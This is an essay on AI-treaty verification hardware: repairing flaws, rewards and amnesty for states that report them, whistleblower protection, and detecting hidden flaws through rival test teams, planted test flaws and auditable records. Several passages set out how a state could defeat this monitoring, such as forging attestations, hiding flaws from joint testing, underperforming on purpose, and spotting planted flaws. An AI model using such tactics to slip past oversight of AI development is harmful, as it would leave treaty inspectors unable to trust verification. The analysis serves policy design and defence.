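In 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. A contributor who had spent two years gaining the maintainers' trust had planted a back door in an update. Part of the code that activated it was in the release package but missing from the public source code, so anyone who read only the source would have missed that part.

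States A and B can guard against that trick with reproducible builds. Each state reads the repair's source code, compiles it on its own computers and checks that the resulting file is identical, bit for bit, to the one the devices will run. The change should be as small as possible and come with an explanation of every line. After the repair is installed, B can hand over its original attack, and A can confirm that it works on the old version and fails on the new one.

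Such scrutiny rules out the method Zcash used in 2018. The four insiders hid the repair inside a larger upgrade, which worked because others trusted the company. A rival's engineers would have asked why the upgrade replaced the proof system, and without an explanation they would have suspected a planted flaw. The 2026 approach fits joint vetting better. Software that only switches a function off is short, so a suspicious engineer can check within hours that it does nothing else. The office could install it immediately and then take several weeks to vet the real repair.

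Formal verification can go further than reading code, because it proves mathematically that a design meets its specification. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* describes an early version of such a proof for the corrected Orchard circuit, written in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. The auditors report high confidence in the circuit's soundness but warn that an area where they found no flaw may still have one. A proof also has to cover the right property in full. The Zcash team's attempt to write a security proof for its original system did not expose the 2018 flaw.

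A vendor in A may refuse to show B the code of its chip. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round this, in which the vendor builds a mathematical certificate that its secret system always meets a public specification, then proves in zero knowledge that the certificate is valid. B still has to know that the chips in A's data centres run that system. Attestation would normally confirm this, but if attestation is what is being repaired, inspectors have to load the software themselves or remove chips for examination.

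New cryptographic parameters need a different safeguard, because a party that generates them alone might keep a secret that allows forgery. In a ceremony like Zcash's, many participants each contribute a random secret and destroy it, and the result is safe if even one of them is honest. A and B could both take part, so each would need to trust only its own contribution. The 2018 flaw shows the limit of this protection, since the published record of an honestly run ceremony contained the elements a forger needed.

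No party can read a replacement chip the way it reads code, and tearing down samples won't reveal a flaw in the blueprint that both states missed. A and B could therefore keep the old chip running beside the new one during the 18-month replacement and require both to sign every record. To forge a record, a state that had planted a flaw in the new chip would also have to exploit the known flaw in the old one while inspectors were watching for it.

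## Rewards, amnesty and protection for those who report

A repair can begin only after somebody reports the flaw, and a duty to report has little effect on a state that expects no penalty for staying silent. The parties to an agreement can also encourage reporting by rewarding a state that reports, reducing the harm it suffers from reporting, or forgiving some of what it did beforehand.

### How large a reward has to be

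The earlier model of the finder's choice combined the benefits and costs of reporting in one number. An agreement can influence them separately, so let *R* now mean only the reward, and let *c* be the cost of reporting, including suspicion and lost computing time. *V* is the value of keeping the flaw, as derived in that model. If others expose the state's silence, which happens with probability π, the state pays a penalty, *F*. It reports when

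*R* − *c* ≥ *V* − π*F*

If *c* = 0.3, π = 0.2 and *F* = 2, the expected penalty for silence is 0.4. In the earlier example, *V* was 0.68 for a flaw that was likely to last, so the reward must be at least 0.68 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.58. If somebody else will probably find the flaw soon, *V* is 0.57 and the reward must be at least 0.47. These are large rewards, since 1 is the most the flaw could gain for its holder in a single year.

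A state that keeps a flaw only as insurance, in case its rival abandons the agreement, needs a much smaller reward to report it. A flaw that was likely to last was worth 0.22 to such a state, and a reward of 0.12 is enough. Otherwise the flaw was worth 0.09, and the state would report it without a reward.

The numbers are illustrative, and the condition assumes that the state makes a single, final decision. A real government could wait and report later, and it could not measure suspicion to one decimal place. Still, the condition shows that cutting *c* by 0.1 has the same effect as adding 0.1 to the reward, and it may be cheaper. Detecting silence more reliably would raise π, which would also reduce the reward needed.

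### Rewards that a state would value

Cash, the most obvious reward, would matter little to a state. A government that spends billions on intelligence every year is unlikely to disclose a useful flaw for ten million dollars. A and B would also supply most of the treaty body's budget, so each would be funding part of its own reward.

Extra inspections might be worth more. Under *Article X* of the draft treaty, the agency can inspect a suspected site at short notice, but only if a majority of its council agrees and normally no more than 20 times a year in any one state. A state that reported a serious flaw could earn one inspection of its choice without a vote. This would appeal most to a state that distrusts its rival. The treaty body should not reward a state by inspecting it less, because that would help a state that had used the flaw before reporting it to hide the evidence.

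Access to the repaired technology is another possible reward, and public health offers some evidence that such rewards work. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) studied meningitis reports from 54 African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated and paid special attention to travellers from countries where the disease was common, which gave governments a reason to hide cases. Between 1989 and 1995, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend.

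In 1996 the WHO and its partners began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their cases had passed a threshold. The share of countries reporting then grew by about six percentage points a year relative to the original trend. Measles reports, used for comparison, showed no significant change in either period.

Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that a study like this cannot prove cause and effect. The WHO also standardised its reporting methods when the vaccine programme began, which probably explains part of the increase. But better methods should have helped most in the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries most prone to epidemics, and the increase was larger outside it. The earlier fall was also concentrated outside the belt, perhaps because a country with a history of large epidemics could not plausibly report none. A state that has found a flaw can more plausibly report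 nothing, since nobody expects it to find one in any particular year.

The comparison has a limit, because B will receive repaired chips whether or not it reported the flaw. The treaty body could deliver the reporter's chips first, but inspectors may want to start with the data centres that pose the greatest risk. Paying for the reporter's replacements would be simpler. Replacing 100,000 chips at 30,000 dollars each would cost three billion dollars, a significant sum even for a rich government. The agreement should promise this payment in advance, because those who share information can otherwise go unrewarded. *The End of the Beginning?*, a paper on pandemic research, recounts that southern African scientists shared early data on the Omicron variant of COVID-19, yet patients there were often the last to get vaccines based on such data.

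Public recognition costs less to provide than other rewards. The US National Security Agency seems to have valued public credit when it reported the Windows certificate flaw in 2020. A record of reporting flaws could also help a state if others later dispute its good faith. Some states will prefer to stay anonymous because a report reveals what their experts can do, so the reporting state should choose whether the treaty body names it.

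### How reporting gets punished

These rewards will achieve little if other states respond to a report by punishing whoever made it. Governments that report outbreaks of disease have long faced this problem. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, model it as a game between a country, its trading partners and the WHO. The country decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks and whether to report one that it finds. If it reports, the WHO sends medical help and the trading partners impose restrictions. In the simplest version, the country reports if

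*S* ≤ (*e*₀ − *e*₁) × *y*

Here *S* is the cost of the restrictions, and *y* is the harm an epidemic would do at home. The chance that the outbreak becomes an epidemic is *e*₀ without help and *e*₁ with it. The condition leaves out harm to other countries, so a government may stay silent when a report would do far more good than damage. In 1991 Peru reported a cholera outbreak, and its neighbours banned its food. Peru lost 790 million dollars in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in illness and lost work.

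In this game, the WHO can offer help, but trading partners decide on restrictions, and the two do not coordinate. An AI agreement could have the same weakness. The treaty body would control the rewards, while B would control many of the punishments A fears most, such as limits on trade in chips.

Restrictions on countries that have reported nothing make reporting more likely. If existing restrictions already impose a loss of *S*₀ on such a country, a report adds only *S* − *S*₀. A treaty body that routinely and thoroughly inspects every party therefore reduces the additional loss from reporting. Audits could have a similar effect if they credibly revealed how likely each country was to have an outbreak. The safest countries would ask for an audit, which would increase suspicion of the others, so the safest of those would ask too, and so on.

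In the model, better tests for disease can, but need not, reduce reporting. They make a report more convincing, so trading partners respond more harshly, and they make silence more reassuring. The same could be true of the zero-knowledge proofs of flaws described earlier, because a state might hesitate to offer a proof that gave its rival a stronger case for sanctions. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan 2011), the published version of the model, finds that informal sources of information are less likely to discourage disclosure, which is one argument for protecting whistleblowers.

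The best-known recent example of punishment came in November 2021, when scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified Omicron and quickly shared their data. Britain banned flights from the region and many countries followed. In *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021), the South African foreign ministry (DIRCO) called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". It added that other countries had found new variants in people with no recent link to southern Africa, and had faced a very different reaction. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, when the variant was already dominant there, according to the paper *Omicron*.

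The same thing happened in May 2026, after the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda reported a rare strain of Ebola. According to Tasamba's *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026), Canada and the United States suspended visas for residents of both countries and of South Sudan. Uganda, itself a target, limited travel from Congo. According to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), the head of the WHO objected that Uganda was reporting openly, and that continued restrictions hurt its economy but did little to stop the disease's spread. Yet the governments that imposed restrictions had reason to be afraid. By 17 November, the epidemic had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, according to the WHO (2026).

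States will therefore want to protect themselves after a report, and some measures may be justified. Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2022), in *Travel restrictions and variants of concern*, accept that some travel limits slowed the spread of COVID-19 in particular settings. They point out that the International Health Regulations allow restrictions, but none that are tighter than reasonably available alternatives. An AI agreement needs a similar distinction between protection and punishment:

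> A report under this article is not evidence of a violation. No Party or organ of the treaty body shall penalise the reporting Party because of the report. Protective measures shall be no stricter than necessary and shall apply equally to all Parties that use the component.

Under this clause, a report by itself cannot trigger sanctions. If the flaw requires a shutdown, B's data centres stop along with A's. The state with more chips still loses more computing, so the treaty body should try extra inspections before it orders a shutdown. B could also punish A under another pretext, so A would need a way to claim compensation. If the clause cut *c* from 0.3 to 0.1, the reward in the opening example would fall from 0.58 to 0.38.

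Compensation can also be automatic. Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?*, published in October 2026, proposes a fund that would pay countries for reporting outbreaks. The fund would make fixed payments once an international health emergency was formally declared, with more for poorer countries and nothing for rich ones. Automatic payment is worth copying because rivals couldn't delay it while experts argue about the damage. The emergency trigger is less suitable because a country that reported early enough to prevent an emergency would get nothing. A fund for verification flaws should instead pay once engineers confirm the flaw, even if nobody has exploited it.

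### What confession should cost

A state that has used a flaw has more to fear from reporting it than a state that has only found it. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) is the standard economic analysis of such confessions. In its basic model, an offender who keeps quiet is caught with probability π and pays *F*, so the expected penalty is π*F*. If the authority charges π*F* to anyone who confesses, offenders expect to pay no more by confessing than by keeping quiet. Anyone considering the offence still expects to pay the same amount, so deterrence does not change, and the authority no longer needs to investigate those who confess.

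The discount for confessing is *F* − π*F*, where *F* is the penalty and π is the chance of getting caught. If π is 0.2, the discount is 80 per cent of the penalty. The less evidence investigators have, the larger the discount should be. Kaplow and Shavell think that authorities often offer too small a discount in practice. They also show that self-reporting becomes more useful, relative to ordinary enforcement, when investigators make mistakes, as inspectors who rely on new verification technology surely will. But some offenders will still stay silent because they know their own chance of getting caught is unusually low.

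Competition authorities have used this idea against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. The US Justice Department has offered leniency since 1978, but few companies applied until 1993, when it made amnesty automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began and extended protection to cooperating employees. Applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. The European Union gives the first company full immunity and later ones reduced fines. In 2016 the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel, while its partners paid 2.9 billion between them.

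Researchers have difficulty showing that leniency prevents cartels, since nobody can count the ones that remain hidden. Nathan Miller's 2009 study of 20 years of US cases found that discoveries jumped after the 1993 reform, then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. In a laboratory experiment that Maria Bigoni and colleagues published in 2012, leniency also reduced the number of cartels, but prices fell only when the person who reported one received a reward.

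First-in-only immunity works because each member of a cartel knows that the others could confess first, but a state that cheats alone has no partner who could do so. The rule would still put pressure on A if B might find the same flaw, because B's report would end A's chance of amnesty. It would also put pressure on A if A had shared the flaw with an ally or bought it from a company. Once B has reported the flaw, the treaty body still needs to know which of A's past attestations were false. A smaller reduction in the penalty, like the one the European Union gives to later applicants, would give A a reason to disclose them.

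Arms control bodies have dealt with confessions case by case. Libya admitted in December 2003 that it had worked secretly on nuclear weapons. The IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, but referred the matter to the UN Security Council only for information and praised the country's cooperation. In 2004 South Korea revealed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The board expressed serious concern but did not formally find a breach. Leniency may not have caused either confession, since Western agencies had just intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, and South Korea had accepted more intrusive inspections.

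Libya's later history would make some governments wary of confessing. Rebels with NATO air support overthrew its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011, and North Korea has often cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. A treaty amnesty can waive only the treaty's own penalties, so a government may still fear other consequences of confessing.

### A state that has cheated for a year

Suppose A has forged attestations for a year to hide a large training run, and nobody has noticed. The penalty for this is higher than for only keeping quiet about the flaw, so let *F* be 5. As before, π is 0.2, *c* is 0.3 and the flaw's future value to A is 0.68. The treaty body pays no reward to a state that has used the flaw it reports.

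If A stays silent, its expected payoff is 0.68 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.32. If it confesses and receives a reduced penalty, *x*, its payoff is −0.3 − *x*, so it confesses only if *x* is no more than 0.02. Under Kaplow and Shavell's basic rule, the penalty would be 1. Their offender has already finished the offence and gives up nothing by confessing, while A would lose a working flaw and bear the cost of a report.

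| Amnesty | What A pays | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | Confesses, by a narrow margin |
| Partial: 80 per cent off | 1 | Stays silent |
| Partial: half off | 2.5 | Stays silent |
| Full within 90 days of first use, half off afterwards | 2.5 | Stays silent, because its 90 days have passed |
| Full during a single 90-day window, open to all | 0 | Confesses, unless it expects another window |

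A deadline that runs from first use may encourage an early confession, but it gives a state that misses it good reason to continue. Partial amnesty fails here because the chance of exposure, π, is too low. If π rose to 0.4, a state facing the same penalty would accept a loss of up to 1.02 to confess, and the 80 per cent discount would work. Even full amnesty cannot induce the most skilful cheats to confess. The nearly traceless flaw in the earlier model was worth 1.83, which would make silence worth 0.83 to A.

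Full amnesty should cancel the penalty but should not let A keep what it gained. A should have to delete the model it trained illegally or put it under the treaty body's supervision, because otherwise other states would still face the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent. A should also have to identify every false attestation. These conditions make confession less attractive. If giving up the model lowers A's payoff by another 0.4, A will confess only if π is at least 28 per cent.

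A state may cheat more readily if it knows it can confess later and receive amnesty. In the example, this effect is tiny, because full amnesty leaves A only 0.02 better off than silence.

The objection is much stronger if A can wait until the treaty body is about to catch it. Suppose A gets warning in half the cases in which it would be caught, perhaps because an inspector asks for a particular set of records. If amnesty is still available, A can confess at that point. Its chance of being penalised then falls from 20 to 10 per cent, and its expected penalty from 1 to 0.5.

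The amnesty should therefore end when the treaty body opens an inquiry into the violation, even if A doesn't know about it. The flaw office could file a hash commitment to its suspicions that day and reveal them later, which would prove that A had confessed too late. A late confession could still reduce A's penalty slightly, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend when the evidence is already strong.

Repeated amnesties create a similar problem. Italy has forgiven unpaid taxes so often that a taxpayer can reasonably wait for the next offer. The parties could instead offer a single amnesty period, when the agreement takes effect, for flaws that states collected while negotiating it. States would have broken no treaty duty by then, so the parties would have little to forgive, and they might receive many reports.

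A also has to believe that the promise of amnesty will hold. B's politicians would be furious to learn that A had trained a forbidden model for a year and would go unpunished. If the council had to approve each amnesty and B could block it, A would be foolish to confess. The treaty should state the conditions for amnesty, and independent officials should decide only whether A has met them.

### Paying and protecting people

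Cash matters much more to a person or small laboratory than to a state. For an independent researcher, *V* is roughly what a buyer will pay. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense advertised prices of five to seven million dollars for ways to break into an iPhone. In 2025 Apple raised its top reward for such an attack to two million dollars, before bonuses. Many researchers will accept less from a buyer who intends to repair the flaw, partly because they can then talk about their work. The Zero Day Initiative has bought flaws from researchers since 2005 and passes them to vendors. It normally gives vendors 120 days before it publishes.

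A treaty body could offer rewards that compete with what brokers pay. Replacing four million chips would cost 120 billion dollars, 6,000 times as much as a reward of 20 million. To find flaws, researchers would need published designs and devices to test. For a government laboratory, a research grant to the laboratory itself might work better than a payment to the national treasury, because its staff would then have a reason to argue for disclosure when their government considered keeping a flaw secret.

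Researchers also need legal protection, such as a safe harbour for people who look for flaws in good faith and report them. Belgium has had one in law since 2023, covering people who test systems without permission if they report promptly and publish only with the national cybersecurity centre's consent. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the research-protection project disclose.io, describes weaker protection in the United States, where researchers depend largely on a Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith work under a 1986 computer crime law. The department can change that policy. The researchers' exemption from copyright law also needs regular renewal, with petitions due in August 2026. Latvia was consulting on its own safe harbour that month.

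A researcher who tests a treaty device could face prosecution in A, a lawsuit from the chipmaker and an accusation of espionage in B. The agreement should therefore require every party to provide the same safe harbour from civil claims and criminal charges for work on listed components. It should also exempt this work from the draft treaty's penalties for restricted research. China would have to adjust its limits on what researchers may tell foreigners, perhaps by treating the flaw office as a vendor.

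Recent proposals for reporting flaws in AI systems offer a partial model for shared verification technology. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, called for standard report forms, safe harbours for outside testers and a centre to pass reports to every affected developer. A shared centre would help because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others, just as a chip flaw affects every state that uses the chip. A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 would protect employees who report security lapses that could allow the theft of advanced AI technology. California's protections for staff of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks took effect in January 2026. Rewards are growing as well. According to *Policy Pulse*, the Zero Day Initiative added AI infrastructure and coding agents to the targets of its October 2026 hacking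 contest in Ireland.

### Article X and state secrets

Unlike these measures, the whistleblower paragraph of the draft treaty's *Article X* might help an intelligence officer in A who knows that the agency is hoarding a flaw in a treaty chip. It covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers who give credible information in good faith, as well as their families and close associates. States must protect them from dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment and other retaliation. Non-disclosure agreements cannot prevent protected reports. States must also offer whistleblowers asylum and safe travel, and mistreating one violates the treaty.

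The paragraph applies to actual or planned violations and to activities that carry a serious risk of human extinction. Its examples include "evasion of verification", which would cover an officer who knows that A is using a flaw to cheat, but probably not one who knows only that A has found a flaw and kept it secret. Adding "a known flaw in listed technology" to the examples would close this gap, especially if the treaty also required states to report such flaws.

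The conflict with secrecy laws is harder to resolve. *Article X* makes restrictive contracts void, but officials also have duties under criminal law. In the United States it is a crime to reveal classified information about the design or use of cryptographic devices, and Britain's Official Secrets Act has no general public-interest defence. The ban on retaliation covers criminal prosecution, so A would have to create an exception in its own law before the ban could protect its officials. Vil Mirzayanov, the chemist who helped to expose the Novichok programme, had no such exception to protect him. Russia arrested him in 1992 and tried him for revealing state secrets, before dropping the case in 1994.

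*Article X* also allows whistleblowers to take their information to any party, which is dangerous when the information is about a flaw. An officer from A could give B a usable weakness and then receive asylum there. A would see little difference between this and defection, and B's intelligence service might encourage it. States would be more likely to accept a narrower rule that made disclosure lawful only to a few cleared officials in the flaw office, and only for what they need to repair the flaw. The officer could say that the chip's key leaks, but not who discovered this or which operations relied on it. If A retaliated, the officer could still receive asylum, preferably in a neutral country.

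A government might still refuse to let officials report a classified flaw to an international body. It could instead appoint a domestic inspector with access to secret programmes and a duty to inform the flaw office. This would protect secrets better, but a whistleblower would have to trust an official the government had chosen.

### Rewards that people can abuse

Any reward for reporting flaws attracts some people who want the money more than the repair. They may split one flaw into several reports or submit many worthless ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their reward programme in January 2026 after being overwhelmed by poor reports written with AI. A treaty body could pay according to the seriousness of the failure instead of the number of reports, and ask for a small deposit, refunded if the report is genuine.

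Insiders can abuse rewards too. In 2022 HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes, dismissed an employee who had read other people's reports and submitted the flaws to customers as his own. A payment can also buy silence. In 2016, after hackers stole data about millions of Uber's users, the company paid them 100,000 dollars through its reward programme and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. A jury later convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing an investigation of the company. Under an AI agreement, state A might pay a researcher to report a flaw only to A. The agreement should make such contracts void and treat them as concealment.

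The most serious abuse would be to plant a flaw in order to report it. Suppose the reward is 0.58, the cost of reporting is 0.3 and the penalty for planting a flaw is 2. If *d* is the chance that investigators trace the flaw to the state that planted it, and a state that gets caught loses the reward, it can expect

(1 − *d*) × 0.58 − 0.3 − 2*d*

This is positive when *d* is below about 11 per cent. Planting a flaw would then be profitable, and tracing a well-made one could easily be that unreliable. The treaty body could refuse rewards for flaws in parts that the reporter's own engineers designed, but in a joint project that might exclude almost every flaw.

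It could also choose rewards that offer little to a state that created the problem. A state might plant a flaw to gain an extra inspection, but free replacement chips would only restore what it had before. A reward that reimbursed only the cost of reporting would make planting unprofitable at any value of *d*. But a reward of 0.3 would no longer persuade a state to report a flaw worth 0.68 to it, unless the chance of exposing its silence rose from 20 to 34 per cent.

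## Detecting a state that stays silent

Penalties for silence work only if others have a realistic chance, π, of exposing it. Raising π is difficult because a state that has found a flaw and hidden it looks the same from outside as a state that has found nothing. This also makes it hard for an innocent state to clear itself. The NSA, for instance, could deny having known about Heartbleed but had no way to prove that it hadn't.

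A treaty body could compare the findings of rival test teams, plant test flaws, re-examine old records, and rely on insiders and intelligence services. Software researchers have studied the statistics behind the first two checks, but their testers had no reason to hide what they found. Applying these checks to rival states extrapolates from that research, and there is no public record of a treaty body trying it.

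### Two teams and two sealed lists

Suppose the treaty body gives identical copies of a new network tap to a team from State A and a team from State B. Each team searches alone for 60 days, then puts a sealed list of its findings in escrow, with a hash commitment so that it can't change the list later. The treaty body opens both lists at the same time. Without the seals, B could wait for A's list and report only what A had already exposed.

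As in the earlier example of two test teams, the overlap between the lists gives an estimate of how many flaws the tap contains. Biologists, who devised the method to count animals, call it capture–recapture. If the teams report *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If team A reports 20 flaws and team B reports 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. Together the teams have reported 25 different flaws, so about five remain unreported.

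Now suppose B's team found the same 15 flaws but hides five of them:

| Flaws that B hides | B reports | In common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| Five that A also found | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Five that A missed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Five chosen at random | 10 | About 6.7 | About 30 |

An estimate of 40 might look suspicious, but B gains only by hiding flaws that A missed, not ones A has reported. If B hides the flaws A missed, the estimate falls to 20, the number of different flaws on the two lists, so the tap appears to have none left. B can't know in advance which flaws A has found, but if it hides some at random, the estimate stays about the same on average. Capture–recapture therefore can't show by itself that a state is hiding flaws.

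Honest teams can also produce any of these numbers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) explains that inspectors find fewer defects in common when they specialise and more when they collaborate. If A's engineers probe the tap's hardware and B's read its code, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. The number of shared flaws also depends on judgement, because two reports may describe the same flaw differently. If the judges count only eight of the ten shared flaws as matches, the estimate rises from 30 to 37.5.

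Chance adds more uncertainty. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer ranges to single estimates because ranges convey more information. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 25 to 36 flaws when B reports everything, and 25 to 54 when it hides five that A also found. The ranges overlap so much that one round of testing couldn't distinguish the two cases.

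Briand and colleagues tested the method on eight documents with 15 to 29 known defects each, using data from inspections by software professionals at a NASA centre. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to be useful. With three, the version they recommend typically underestimated the number of defects by 27 per cent. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates, which they attribute to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review of work since 1992, concludes that experience of using the method in practice is still needed.

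Each state could enter three teams to bring the total above four, but all of A's teams would answer to the same government, which could order them to hide the same flaw. Teams from third countries would be more useful, since they might find and report what both rivals had hidden.

The lists are more informative about particular kinds of flaw than about the total. Suppose B's team usually finds half of the flaws that A finds, but reports none of the eight ways to extract a key that A has found over several rounds. If each discovery is independent, an honest team would miss all eight only 0.4 per cent of the time. B might still have an innocent explanation, such as lacking the right laboratory equipment, which inspectors could check.

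Each state could also certify that its list is complete. If a stolen document later showed that B's team had found a flaw missing from its list, B would have made a false declaration instead of merely staying silent.

### Test flaws

The software engineer Harlan Mills proposed in 1972 that developers plant known defects in a program before testing it. If testers find 60 per cent of the planted defects, they have probably found about 60 per cent of the real ones too. A neutral body could use planted flaws to test honesty as well as skill. It would plant them only in copies made for testing, never in devices that the states rely on. A team that wanted to hide a serious flaw so its government could use it would have to worry that the neutral body had planted it.

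Suppose an honest team finds each of the five test flaws independently with probability 0.6. It misses all five with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, so a list without any of them would look like strong evidence of concealment. However, if the treaty body ran 40 such tests a year, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one such list even if every team were honest.

The 1 per cent figure also depends on a good estimate of the team's skill. A team that found six of ten earlier test flaws might have a true success rate between about 26 and 88 per cent. If the true rate were 26 per cent, the team would miss all five flaws 22 per cent of the time.

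The calculation also assumes that missing one flaw doesn't make the team more likely to miss another. But a team that lacks one technique could miss all five flaws if they are of the same kind. Suppose this happens in one round out of five, and in the other rounds the team finds each flaw with probability 0.75. Its average success rate is still 0.6, but the chance that it misses all five is 20 per cent.

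These differences have a large effect on what the treaty body should conclude. Suppose it thought before the test that there was a 10 per cent chance that B was hiding flaws, and that a state hiding flaws would report none of the five:

| Honest team's skill | Chance that it misses all five | Chance that B is hiding flaws, if it reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Finds each with probability 0.6, independently | 1% | 92% |
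| Finds each with probability 0.26, independently | 22% | 33% |
| Averages 0.6, but misses everything in one round out of five | 20% | 36% |

A state could also perform badly on purpose in early rounds to make later failures look normal. The treaty body could guard against this by giving the test copy to an AI model that anyone can buy. If the model found a flaw within an hour and B's specialists reported nothing, B would struggle to claim that they lacked the skill to find it.

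Test flaws are much less likely to expose a state that hides only one flaw than one that hides many. An honest team that finds 60% of test flaws still misses two in five on average, so a single missing flaw is only weak evidence of concealment.

The method fails if a team can recognise the planted flaws, because it can then report all of them and keep the real ones secret. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight automated bug-finding programs on 20 targets, using more than 80 years of processor time. The programs found many of the planted bugs, most of which had been inserted by automated tools, but none of the 50 known real ones. The planted bugs tended to be in code that runs often, and such bugs can also have obviously machine-made variable names. AI models search code differently from those older programs, so the difference in difficulty between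 finding planted and real bugs may have changed.

Other studies disagree about whether planted or natural flaws are harder to find. According to Briand and colleagues, John Musa and his co-authors argued in 1984 that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Andrews, a computer scientist at the University of Western Ontario, found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while faults made by small systematic changes to the code were about as hard to detect as real ones. How people plant a flaw evidently has a large effect on how hard it is to find, so the neutral body should try its test flaws on its own team before using them to judge a state.

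A state that could compare the test copy with the version in its own data centres would easily spot even a natural-looking test flaw, since any difference might be a test. Test flaws are therefore most useful in a version that neither state has installed yet. This round of testing could be part of the kind of assessment that the IAEA already requires before it deploys equipment. The neutral body could also use real flaws that its own engineers had found in the new version, leaving them in place until both teams had deposited their lists and then repairing them before release.

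### Records that inspectors can re-examine

A flaw reported today may explain an anomaly in last year's records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to keep such records without revealing secrets to a rival. Taps at the edge of the data centre hash all traffic entering or leaving it. The checking state receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the original data. An auditor can later choose a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the auditor.

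The auditor doesn't need to check every record. According to the proposal, if an operator has misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record. Once a flaw is public, the auditor can focus on the records it could have affected. Suppose investigators learn that the flaw affects only one type of chip, and that one in 20 of that chip's records would be false if A had exploited it. Sixty random checks of those records would then have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false record.

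Records have several gaps, however. Taps at the edge of a data centre don't directly reveal a secret training run inside it, though they make it harder to move the results out. To check old traffic against a declared run, investigators must repeat the computation precisely, a problem the proposal leaves to other research. If the flaw is in the tap itself, the hashes may be unreliable. Above all, the records can't reveal that a state knows of a flaw if it has never used it.

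A hoarder might leave other traces, though. Suppose A removes one model of tap from its three most secret laboratories in March, and B reports in November that this model leaks data. The timing suggests that A knew, but A could say the removal was routine maintenance. The treaty could require states to record the reason for every such change when they make it, which would make a false excuse harder to invent afterwards. To avoid suspicion, a state would then have to leave its own laboratories exposed to the flaw, which would make keeping it secret less attractive.

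Records made inside a government would be better evidence. If A's equities board had discussed the flaw, its minutes would show when A knew and who wanted to keep the flaw secret. A would probably refuse to let a rival read them, but it might accept a neutral official who could request only the entries about a flaw that was already public. A government could still avoid writing anything down, and then only its staff could reveal what it had known.

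### Insiders and intelligence

Baker and colleagues point out that anyone involved in getting round a technical check might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many claims about AI development. But both reports mostly concern violations, and keeping a flaw secret without using it takes far fewer people than secretly training a large model.

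OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, according to Baker and colleagues. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a secret in any month, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one would do so within a year. For ten intelligence officers with the same individual risk, the chance would be only 30 per cent after three years. The 0.1 per cent figure is invented and real officers may be more discreet, but at any given individual risk, a larger group is more likely to leak. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people needed for AI development. It could also reduce the number needed to find flaws, since Taylor Hornby found the Orchard flaw with the help of an AI model.

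Interviews could make it harder for a state to hide a flaw. Inspectors might ask everyone who tests listed technology whether they know of an unreported flaw, a question narrow enough to protect other secrets. An officer who knew of one would have to lie or refuse to answer, and some might report it through the protected whistleblower channels instead.

Intelligence services can look for evidence without the other state's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. They also suggest that third countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to expose the other's violations. This reasoning is weaker for hidden flaws. If B's spies learn how A can forge attestations, B can forge them too and may also keep the secret.

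If B wants to accuse A, it may have to reveal how it knows. In 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. They had intercepted it on a route that carried American diplomatic messages, and telling Washington would have revealed that Britain was monitoring that route. Britain therefore obtained another copy in Mexico and waited about a month before showing the Americans the text.

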